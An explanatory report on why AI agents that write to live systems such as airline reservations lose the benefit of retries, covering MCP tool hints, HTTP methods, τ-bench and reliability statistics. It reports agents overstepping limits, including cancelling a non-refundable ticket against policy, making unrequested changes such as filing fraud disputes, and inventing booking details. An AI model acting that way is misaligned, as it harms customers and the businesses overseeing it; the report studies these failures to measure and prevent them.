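# Irreversible actions by deployed AI agents: why changes to systems of record lose the benefit of retries

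## Reads, writes and systems of record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in several steps. Some agents only look things up and draft text, while others cancel orders, move passengers to different flights and issue refunds. Language models make mistakes, and a common remedy is to let the model try several times and keep the best result. This works well for an agent that drafts letters, because four bad drafts do little harm if the fifth is good. But an agent that rebooks a flight changes a live booking on its first attempt, and often nobody can tell right away that the change is wrong or fully undo it later. An irreversible change may still be minor, such as the loss of a window seat, and a large mistaken payment may be recovered in full the next day.

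A model only produces text. To make a tool call, it writes the tool's name and inputs, and a program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In its announcement *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. In an example from the MCP specification's chapter on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), the model calls `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the server, the program that offers the tool, returns the temperature and sky conditions. The protocol's designers let the model choose the tool but recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call. In the chapter's example of a failed call, the model enters a departure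 date in the past. The server returns an error that names the problem, and the model can correct the date and call again.

A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact, such as who holds a seat or what a customer paid. If a confirmation email, phone app or staff note differs from it, the organisation goes by the system of record. A read is a tool call that returns information without changing the record. A write is a tool call that changes the record or has another effect outside the agent, such as sending an email.

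A support agent that only answers questions only needs to read the database. If it misquotes a fare, the error may mislead the customer and even cost money, but the next person to look will still find the correct fare in the database. Once the company gives the agent tools to change bookings and issue refunds, an error of the same size goes into the database itself. The check-in desk, the seat map and the accounts department then all use the wrong data.

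In an invented example, a passenger with a Friday seat, bought for $310, asks an airline's AI support agent to change it to Saturday at $340. The agent books Sunday instead. Sunday is a valid date with free seats, so the booking tool returns no error, and the airline's official record in the reservation database now shows the wrong day.

### Reads that change something

Some tools both read and write. For example, a developer can build a flight search that also holds a seat for a few minutes while the customer decides. The agent has only asked for information, but other customers now see one fewer seat.

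A database query that looks like a read can also change data. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a request to fetch data begins with SELECT, so a cautious developer might let an agent run only queries that begin that way. But a SELECT query can call a function, a small program stored in the database. In PostgreSQL, a popular database system, a function by default "can do anything, including modifying the database", according to the manual's *Function Volatility Categories*. The query `SELECT cancel_booking(4711)` would pass the developer's filter and, if someone had written such a function, cancel the booking. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study of how far people can reverse agents' actions, therefore do not accept an opening SELECT as sufficient evidence that a query only reads data.

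Programmers can place a PostgreSQL function in a category whose members should not write to the database. On the project's mailing list, one developer wondered whether the system could use those categories to detect functions that write. Tom Lane, another PostgreSQL developer, replied that the categories exist to guide the query planner and are "NOT meant to be bulletproof".

A single optional input can turn a read into a write. Waghmare and Sufi used an AI system to propose ratings for a sample of tools, and it rated a browser search tool, `browser_find`, as harmless. The rating didn't account for an option that names an output file. When that option contains a filename, the tool saves a file as well as searching.

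### Safe and idempotent requests in HTTP

Web developers faced this problem long before AI agents did. Browsers and other programs reach web servers through a protocol called HTTP, in which every request carries a method, such as GET or POST, that identifies the kind of request. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client, the program sending the request, neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page or a record, is safe. Unsafe methods include POST, which submits data for the server to process, PUT, which replaces a record with a new version, and DELETE.

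This definition depends on what the client asked for, so a safe request can still have side effects. Fielding's example is a click on a web advertisement, where the browser only requests a page, but the request often charges an advertising account. Likewise, the seat search could be a GET request and still meet HTTP's definition of safe, even though its effect makes it a write.

The label is meant to let automatic programs, such as a search engine's crawler, fetch pages without causing harm, but this depends on the people who build websites. Some web editing software puts commands into ordinary links, such as `page?do=delete`, and a crawler that fetches every link on such a site will trigger deletions. Fielding requires the site's owner to disable these commands when they arrive under a safe method. An agent that browses the web is in much the same position as the crawler, since it can't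 reliably tell from a link whether the owner has done so.

HTTP also defines idempotent requests, which have the same intended effect whether the server carries them out once or several times. PUT, DELETE and all safe methods are idempotent. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client can resend an idempotent request without knowing whether the first one got through. It should not automatically resend a POST request unless it knows that repeating the request is harmless or that the first one never took effect.

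Idempotence does not protect against a wrong decision. A PUT request that sets the travel day to Sunday leaves it at Sunday however often the client sends it. If the correct day was Saturday, fixing the error takes a different request, and by then the record has already changed.

The labels can also make a harmless request look risky. A search with many filters may not fit into the web address that a GET request uses, so developers often send it by POST. Caches then skip the request, clients cannot safely retry it, and every system along the way must treat it as a possible change (InfoQ, 2026). In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the web's technical standards, added the QUERY method for this case, the first new method since 2010. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines QUERY as a request that carries content, as POST does, but that the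 server must process safely and idempotently.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's author can attach hints about how the tool behaves. The MCP blog (2026) lists four hints that relate to risk, along with the default a client should assume for each if the author omits it.

| Hint | Question it addresses | Assumed if absent | Possible use by a client |
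|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties or sources? | Yes | If yes, check the output for untrusted content |

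Many servers ship without any hints. The defaults are set for the worst case, but they protect users only if the client applies them, and clients vary in how strictly they do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets a stricter standard for "read-only" than HTTP does for "safe". MCP's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* limits a read-only tool's side effects to the use of computing resources, so the tool can't create, update or delete data in any system. A flight search that holds a seat fails that test, whatever the client intended. This standard is more useful for dealing with an agent's mistakes, because other customers lose the seat even if the agent didn't mean to hold it.

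The destructive hint suits refunds less well, because it separates changes that destroy from changes that only add, and a refund adds a line to the payment ledger. A developer could arguably mark a refund tool as non-destructive in good faith, even though money leaves the company each time an agent calls it.

All four hints are only claims by the tool's author. The protocol's maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. The maintainers compromised by making every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

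An airline that runs its own tool server for its own support agent has little reason to worry about deliberately false hints, but a hint can still be wrong. For example, a programmer might later add the seat hold to the search tool and forget to update the hint. The maintainers advise using hints for decisions such as when to ask for confirmation, and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees. These controls are ordinary code that blocks an action regardless of the hint or the model's output.

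Waghmare and Sufi point out that even an accurate hint omits how to undo the action. They graded 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how far a user could reverse the effects, then worked out what grade the hints alone would imply for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The grades differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, and for 33 of those the hints implied the milder grade. These differences reflect disagreement more than error, because the study's own grades are AI-assisted drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts.

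### τ-bench

To test how well agents handle writes, researchers need a setting where mistakes don't affect real customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline, has become the standard one.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Write tools | 7, including cancelling an order, returning items and changing an address | 6, including booking, cancelling and changing flights |
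| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The other tools are mostly reads, such as looking up an order or searching for direct flights. Each set also includes a calculator and a tool that hands the conversation to a human. The benchmark's count of write tools includes only those that change the database, so it excludes the handover, even though that takes up a person's time.

A second language model plays the customer. It follows a written instruction that the agent never sees, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls. The agent has a policy document with the company's rules and can reach the database only through the tools. The tools enforce some of these rules, such as by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. The agent alone has to apply the others. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, so the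 agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for and enter that number when it books.

In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves the most money and wants to know both amounts. The agent should make a single write, returning the bottle with the refund going to a particular credit card, and its replies should include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The one-change rule makes the task somewhat like a live system, because an agent that starts with the exchange has used up the order's only change.

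Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database is correct, and refined the retail instructions over more than 40 trial runs per task. A program can therefore grade the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer any required information. Reads do not affect the grade, and the conversation can take any course.

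An agent that issues the right return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes. The comparison also misses a wrong write that a later write completely reverses, even though a real customer might have noticed it in between. A failing grade is not always the agent's fault. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) read conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer sometimes strays from its instruction, usually late in a long exchange.

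Unlike an airline's live system, the benchmark also lets researchers run the same task repeatedly from the same starting database, so a wrong booking in one run doesn't affect the next. Yao and colleagues still left out self-reflection, a technique in which an agent reviews a failed attempt and tries again, reasoning that real-world agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

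## How retries raise the success rate, and what they need

In this section, a retry means that the agent starts the task again and decides afresh what to do, rather than resending the same request. To see how much retries can help, suppose an agent gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next.

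### pass@k and pass^k

A single attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is simply

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so pass@3 is 99.9%. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so pass^3 is 72.9%. A person who needs one good draft and can throw the others away has a 99.9% chance of getting it in three tries.

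Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run a task n times, count m successes and estimate from those. For pass@k, most use a formula that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k and its estimator with τ-bench, because they wanted a measure of reliability for work such as customer service. Both estimators consider every possible selection of k attempts from the n recorded ones. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, they are

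pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(m, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, 84 of the 120 possible selections of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 84/120, or 70%. Every selection contains at least one success, because only one attempt failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula overstates pass^k on average. Here it gives 0.9^3 = 72.9% instead of 70%. Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that this amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same successful attempt can count several times.

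When p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 25%, but the shortcut gives 37.5% on average if researchers run the task only twice. They will see two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 100%, 25% and 0% for these three results. The estimator above gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages to the correct 25%. For pass@k, the shortcut's average is too low.

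### Why an average is not enough

Tasks differ in difficulty, and the average success rate does not show by how much. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 90%, but pass^3 is the average of 100% and 51.2%, which is 75.6% instead of 72.9%, and pass@3 falls slightly, from 99.9% to 99.6%. Researchers therefore have to calculate both measures for each task and then average the results.

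The difference can be much larger. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Using the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

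Agents that write to business records show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or refunding part of an order. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. It therefore succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 11% of the tasks, in none on another 11%, and in some but not all on the remaining 78%.

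### A customer gets one attempt

An airline's agent normally handles each customer's request once. If it gets 90% of requests right, about 100 of every 1,000 customers end up with a wrong booking, whether the errors are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few kinds. We can therefore estimate the service's error rate from pass@1, provided the test tasks resemble the real requests.

Some guides for developers mistakenly use pass^k for this. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) takes a flight-rebooking agent that is right 70% of the time, calculates a pass^3 of 34.3%, and suggests that the agent might leave more than half of customers needing human help when it processes multiple requests. But 34.3% is the chance that three particular requests all go right. Only 30% of requests go wrong, and a customer whose own booking is correct is unaffected by errors in other people's. Splunk's *How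 to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI* makes the same mistake in the sentence "Your customers experience pass^k".

pass^k measures consistency on the same request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends it for customer-facing agents, whose users expect them to work every time, and notes that a 75% success rate gives only a 42% chance of three successes in a row. That is the right measure for someone who sends the same request again and again. It doesn't quite fit a customer with three different requests. In the example with half the tasks at p = 1 and half at p = 0.8, three requests picked at random all succeed 72.9% of the time, while pass^3 is 75.6%, because it repeats a single request three times.

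Consistency still matters because it affects what the company can do about errors. Suppose the company receives ten equally common kinds of request. An agent that always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth makes as many mistakes, on average, as an agent with p = 0.9 on every request. The first agent has a pass^20 of 90%, and the company can send the tenth kind to its staff. The second has a pass^20 of 12%, and the company can't safely leave any kind of request to it.

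The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on business tasks. The training raised pass@1 from about 52% to 61%, but pass@5 did not differ significantly, and at 20 attempts the two models were almost indistinguishable. The extra training would hardly matter for drafts, given many attempts and a good way to choose among them. It would prevent about nine errors per 100 requests for live bookings, because the first attempt counts.

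### What pass@k assumes

Pass@k describes a success rate that someone can obtain only if failed attempts leave no trace, something picks out the good attempt, and the attempts are not all wrong in the same way. Many computing tasks come close to meeting these conditions. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents about 100 times on each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Every agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so failed runs used only computing time. A program scored each submission. On one task, writing a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, while the best of 100 agents scored 19.

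Retries need each attempt to leave no trace that could affect the next. Chen and colleagues also ran the programs that Codex wrote in a sandbox, which kept faulty code from changing the host computer or reaching the network. Each attempt at the business tasks described above starts from a fresh copy of the records. Li and colleagues say that two attempts must not share database rows, stored tool results or side effects, because pass@k is otherwise unreliable.

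An airline can't reset its reservation system in this way. When the agent in the earlier example books Sunday instead of Saturday, the airline releases the passenger's Friday seat and another customer may take it. A new attempt starts with a different booking and seat map, and perhaps a different price. Running several attempts at once would be worse, because each would change the records the others read. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for shared business systems in general, and have agents test changes against simulated results instead.

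Retries need a way to choose among the attempts. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 programming problems, with an average of about eight automatic tests per problem. A further-trained version solved 37.7% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers used the tests to choose one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%. The 100 programs were just as good in both cases, but choosing without the tests lost about five sixths of the gain from retrying.

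A booking has no comparable set of tests. The passenger's request for Saturday is not in the database but in the conversation, which the agent has already misread once. Another model or an employee could compare the conversation with the booking, but if they do so only after the write, the wrong booking is already in force.

Retries help little if an agent fails for the same reason each time. If an airline's policy document contains the wrong change fee, an agent that follows it will charge the wrong fee on every attempt. Switching to another model may not help either. Iyengar found that two models from different companies tended to fail on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. This limit applies to drafts as much as to bookings. Live writes, by contrast, remove the clean start for each attempt and, in most cases, the chance to test the results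 and pick one before anything takes effect.

### A model for live writes

A simple model, developed for this report, shows how much of the benefit of retries remains. An agent makes a correct write with probability p. If the write is wrong, someone notices in time with probability d. Once someone notices, they can undo the write with probability r, and the agent then tries again from the original state. The model assumes that p is the same for every attempt, that attempts are unlimited, and that nobody mistakes a correct write for a wrong one.

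Let S be the chance that the record is right in the end. Either the first write is correct, or it is wrong and someone notices and undoes it, which happens with chance (1 − p)dr. In that case the agent is back where it started, with the same chance S of finishing correctly. So

S = p + (1 − p)dr × S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)dr)

| Chance of noticing (d) | Chance of undoing (r) | S when p = 0.9 | S when p = 0.5 |
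|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 97.9% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Any | 0 | 90% | 50% |

The top row applies to someone who drafts a letter and reads every draft carefully, since a bad draft is easy to discard. In the bottom row nobody can undo anything, so the success rate is pass@1. It would also be pass@1 if everything were reversible but nobody ever noticed an error. Because d and r multiply, an airline that spots half of its wrong bookings and can undo half of those gives the agent another chance on only a quarter of the wrong bookings.

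A wrong first write is eventually fixed only if someone notices and undoes the error and the agent then succeeds from the start, so the share that gets fixed is dr × S. With p = 0.9 and d = r = 0.5, this is 0.25 × 92.3%, or about 23%. The other 77% of the benefit of retries is lost. Allowing more attempts would hardly change this, because a single retry already raises the success rate from 90% to 92.25%, and unlimited retries add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that.

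The model is optimistic about retries. A wrong first write is often a sign that the task is hard for this agent, so the next attempt may have a lower chance of success than p. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate stays at 90% even if the company notices and undoes every error. As with pass@k, one has to apply the formula to each kind of task separately and average the results.

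The value of r also depends on how quickly people notice the error, because an error noticed within a minute is usually easier to undo than one discovered at the airport. It depends, too, on the system and on what other people have done since the write.

### When a further attempt is worth its cost

The success rate leaves out money. Let B be the benefit of a correct record, L the loss from a wrong record that stands, and c the cost of undoing a wrong write, including any fees. Suppose the agent has made a wrong booking, someone has noticed, and the airline considers undoing it and letting the agent try once more. The new attempt brings in B with chance p and costs L with chance 1 − p. It covers the cost of the undo only if

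pB − (1 − p)L > c

If someone checks a draft before it is used, c and L are close to zero, so another attempt is worthwhile at almost any chance of success. For a booking, suppose the benefit is $30, the loss L is $100 and the chance of success p is 0.9. A new attempt is then worth $27 − $10 = $17 on average, so it is worthwhile if undoing the wrong booking costs $10, but not if fees bring that cost to $25.

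Rearranging the condition gives p > (L + c) / (L + B). In the example, with an undo cost of $10, the agent needs a success rate above about 85%. If a wrong booking that stands costs $1,000 instead of $100, the agent needs a success rate of 98%. If the undo costs more than B, no success rate is high enough.

This condition compares the new attempt with an alternative that is worth nothing either way, such as passing the case to an employee whose time costs about as much as the correct booking is worth. Other alternatives change the calculation:

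- If the airline would otherwise leave the wrong booking in place and bear the loss L, undoing and retrying is better whenever p(B + L) exceeds c. In the example that is $117, so even a costly undo is worth it.
- If the airline is going to undo the booking in any case, it pays c whatever it does next. The agent should then try again if pB exceeds (1 − p)L.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar trade-off for programs. They let models write up to 200 programs per problem and stopped at the first one that passed a limited set of tests. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty program that passed lost between zero and eight points, depending on the setting. Extra attempts carried no penalty, and the programs, unlike bookings, could be discarded without consequence. Even so, the best number of attempts was often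 five or fewer. For weak models it was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty.

### False alarms

So far, nobody has undone a correct write. In practice, a check that catches errors will also flag some correct bookings. Let f be the chance that a correct write sets off a false alarm, and suppose that staff act on every alarm and succeed in undoing the write with chance r, as before. A correct write then survives with chance 1 − fr, and the formula becomes

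S = p(1 − fr) / (1 − pfr − (1 − p)dr)

With p = 0.9 and d = r = 0.5, false alarms on 10% of correct writes lower the final success rate from 92.3% to 91.9%. If the check flags correct and wrong writes equally often (f = d), then S = p, so retries don't improve the success rate. If it flags every correct write, the success rate falls to 85.7%, below the 90% from leaving every booking alone. When r = 1, S is the share of correct writes among those the check accepts. This matches the ceiling that Iyengar derives for choosing at random among accepted attempts when their number is unlimited.

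False alarms can affect costs much more than they affect the success rate, because most bookings are already correct. Of 1,000 bookings at p = 0.9, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. A check that flags 10% of correct bookings (f = 0.1) and half of wrong ones (d = 0.5) flags 90 correct bookings and 50 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of its alarms are false. For each false alarm, the airline may pay to cancel a booking the passenger wanted and then depend on a new attempt to restore it.

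*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives a general rule for when to act on alarms. A retry repairs some wrong results and damages some correct ones. If the only aim is to raise the success rate, acting on alarms helps when the share of alarms that are genuine exceeds the damage rate divided by the sum of the repair and damage rates. In the airline example, a retry repairs 90% of wrong bookings and damages 10% of correct ones, provided the airline can always undo a booking and keeps whatever the new attempt produces. Acting on alarms therefore helps if more than 10% of them are genuine. Here 36% are, so the check is still useful, at least before the airline counts the fees.

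That result depends heavily on the 90% repair rate, which can fall far below the average success rate. In Hegde's own experiment, a small, older language model solved 27.8% of a set of school mathematics questions on its first attempt, but repaired only 12.3% of the wrong answers it retried. None of the retry rules that Hegde tested improved its accuracy significantly. Hegde estimates that even with a perfect detector of wrong answers and the same number of retries, the model would have solved only 66 more of the 1,319 questions.

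## How often agents write the wrong change, and how it is noticed

The amount retries can add to an agent's success rate on live records depends on the chance p that a write is correct, the chance d that someone notices a wrong write in time, and the chance that the wrong write can be undone. Benchmarks give a rough idea of p. The value of d depends on a company's own checks, which have to work without the answer key that a benchmark provides.

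### Benchmark scores since 2024

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, when they introduced τ-bench in 2024. It completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard, that figure would have been only about 2%, so GPT-4o's successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Agents struggled most with complex reasoning over the database, company-specific rules, and customers with more than one request.

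In 2025 the best models reached 56% on the airline tasks, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard from Princeton University. Those runs used the original tasks, many of which later turned out to be faulty.

More recent scores come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, runs its airline tasks continuously, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the customer. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026) lists a top score of 80.0%, from GPT-5.1, after the run of 20 November 2026. The top 40 entries were within about five percentage points of each other, and GPT-5.1 was not OpenAI's newest model, so the ranking at the top is weak evidence of which model is more capable. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models.

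In March 2026 Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released a third version, τ³-bench. It includes a banking service whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, because the best success rate at launch was about 40% even when Sierra gave them to the agent. Leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

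Agents succeed even less often in spoken conversations. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% under realistic conditions with background noise, accents and interruptions. If a voice agent mishears one letter of a caller's name or email address, it can't confirm who is calling, and the rest of the task fails.

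### Failed tasks and wrong writes

An agent that scores 80% may have made a wrong write in fewer than 20% of tasks. As in the original τ-bench, it can also fail a task by leaving required information out of its messages.

OpenRouter describes several runs by GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. In one, the agent correctly downgraded five reservations from business class to economy but told the customer that this saved $14,965, when it saved $23,553. The task failed even though every write was correct. In another, the tool rejected a new booking because the payments did not add up to the ticket price, and the agent resent the same request dozens of times until it reached the 200-step limit.

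In a third run, the agent did make a wrong write. A customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The airline's policy forbids this, but the agent cancelled the ticket anyway and promised a refund of $208. The same model refused the same request in a different run.

An agent that turns away every customer also passes any task where the correct response is to refuse. In the banking tasks, Sierra found that many models made the requested changes correctly and then made others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed a replacement card. Benchmark failure rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often agents make wrong changes.

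An agent that makes a wrong write rarely recovers. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the earliest action where a run deviated in a way that led to failure. In their statistical model, each additional deviation in a write cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds lowers the success rate to about 24%. Part of this effect arises because runs are graded mainly on the database, which only writes change.

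### Errors in the answer key

Cuadron and colleagues also found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The Princeton page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Other tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the requested change impossible.

These errors make agents look worse than they are. When researchers remove the faulty tasks, accuracy rises substantially and agents' confidence matches their results more closely, because confident agents no longer lose points for correct answers that the key marks as wrong. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three older domains for τ³-bench, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others.

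Yao and colleagues designed the database, wrote the company's rules and scripted the customers, but nearly half of their airline tasks still contained an error. A real airline has less control over all three, so it would have more trouble producing a reliable answer key.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed study of whether agents behave the same way each time is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files.

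Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. For the airline tasks, an AI judge searched each whole conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and cases where the agent let a customer get around the policy.

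The study measures whether results vary between runs by averaging (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Confidence ratings became noticeably more accurate, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Most violations were low or moderate in severity.

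The study's online dashboard has pages for individual models, including *Claude 3 Haiku* (from early 2024), *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. Their figures fit three runs per task rather than the five described in the paper. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, or 26 tasks run three times each, and its consistency score of 0.829 would result if exactly five of those tasks had mixed results. The third and fifth columns below come from similar calculations.

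| Model | Accuracy | Tasks with mixed results | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 7 of 26 | 67 points | 50 of 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 6 of 26 | 27 points | 4 of 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 of 26 | 11 points | 5 of 78 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Claude 3 Haiku's results are fairly consistent because it failed most tasks every time, whereas GPT-5.5 completed most tasks every time. The one-run difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the last column is too small to mean anything.

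The same figures imply that GPT-5.5 failed two or three tasks in all three runs, which accounts for six to nine of its 16 failures. The other seven to ten were on tasks it also completed at least once, so retrying from a clean start would have had a reasonable chance of success. An airline's agent would not have the clean start that the dashboard's runs had.

These results come from only 26 airline tasks and one way of connecting the models to the tools, and the AI judge may make mistakes.

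### Success messages and coded rules

An airline has no stored copy of the correct final database. If it knew what the record should look like after each conversation, it could enter the change without the agent. It has to rely on other signals, each of which misses some errors.

The earliest chance to notice a mistake is when the tool replies. An error message arrives before the record changes, so the agent can correct its request with nothing to undo. But a success message shows only that the system carried out the request, even if the customer wanted something else, as with the Sunday booking.

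A change with invented details can pass a check that looks only at format. In a run that OpenRouter describes, a small Llama model began by sending a change for a reservation number the customer had never given and a passenger, John Doe, who was not in the database. The request was correctly formatted, but the agent went on to fail the task.

A company can also turn its policy into code. Code could easily block GPT-4o mini's forbidden cancellation, because the fare class, time of purchase and insurance are all in the database. This check also runs before the write, so it prevents the error.

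Coded rules can't catch a permitted change that the customer did not want. For example, the rules may allow a move to either Saturday or Sunday when the customer asked for only one of them. The rules also have to be clear enough to express in code and cover the case in question, which is difficult for a bank with hundreds of documents.

### When the policy is ambiguous

Amazon's return policy accepts items in "unused condition" but leaves open whether, for example, shoes tried on at home qualify. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around such ambiguities and combined each with ten simulated customers, giving 400 cases. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each handled every case. The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a human.

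All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of cases and four different outcomes in 13.3%. The researchers also ran each model three times on a smaller set of cases. Two runs agreed 69.5% of the time on average for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers chose these cases because they were ambiguous, so models would presumably agree much more often on ordinary returns. For ten of the requests, two human annotators who had seen only the request and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

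In such cases, there is no correct final record to compare the agent's write against. A disagreement between two models doesn't show that either made a mistake, and a retry may just replace one defensible outcome with another. Two customers with the same request may also get different treatment. When the researchers gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the agents' scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

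Agents told to be very helpful refused fewer returns than agents told to be direct. A company could therefore change how much it pays in refunds by editing a sentence about tone, without changing its return policy.

### A second model's judgment

Unlike coded rules, a second model that reads the conversation has access to what the customer asked for. It can check a write before or after it is made.

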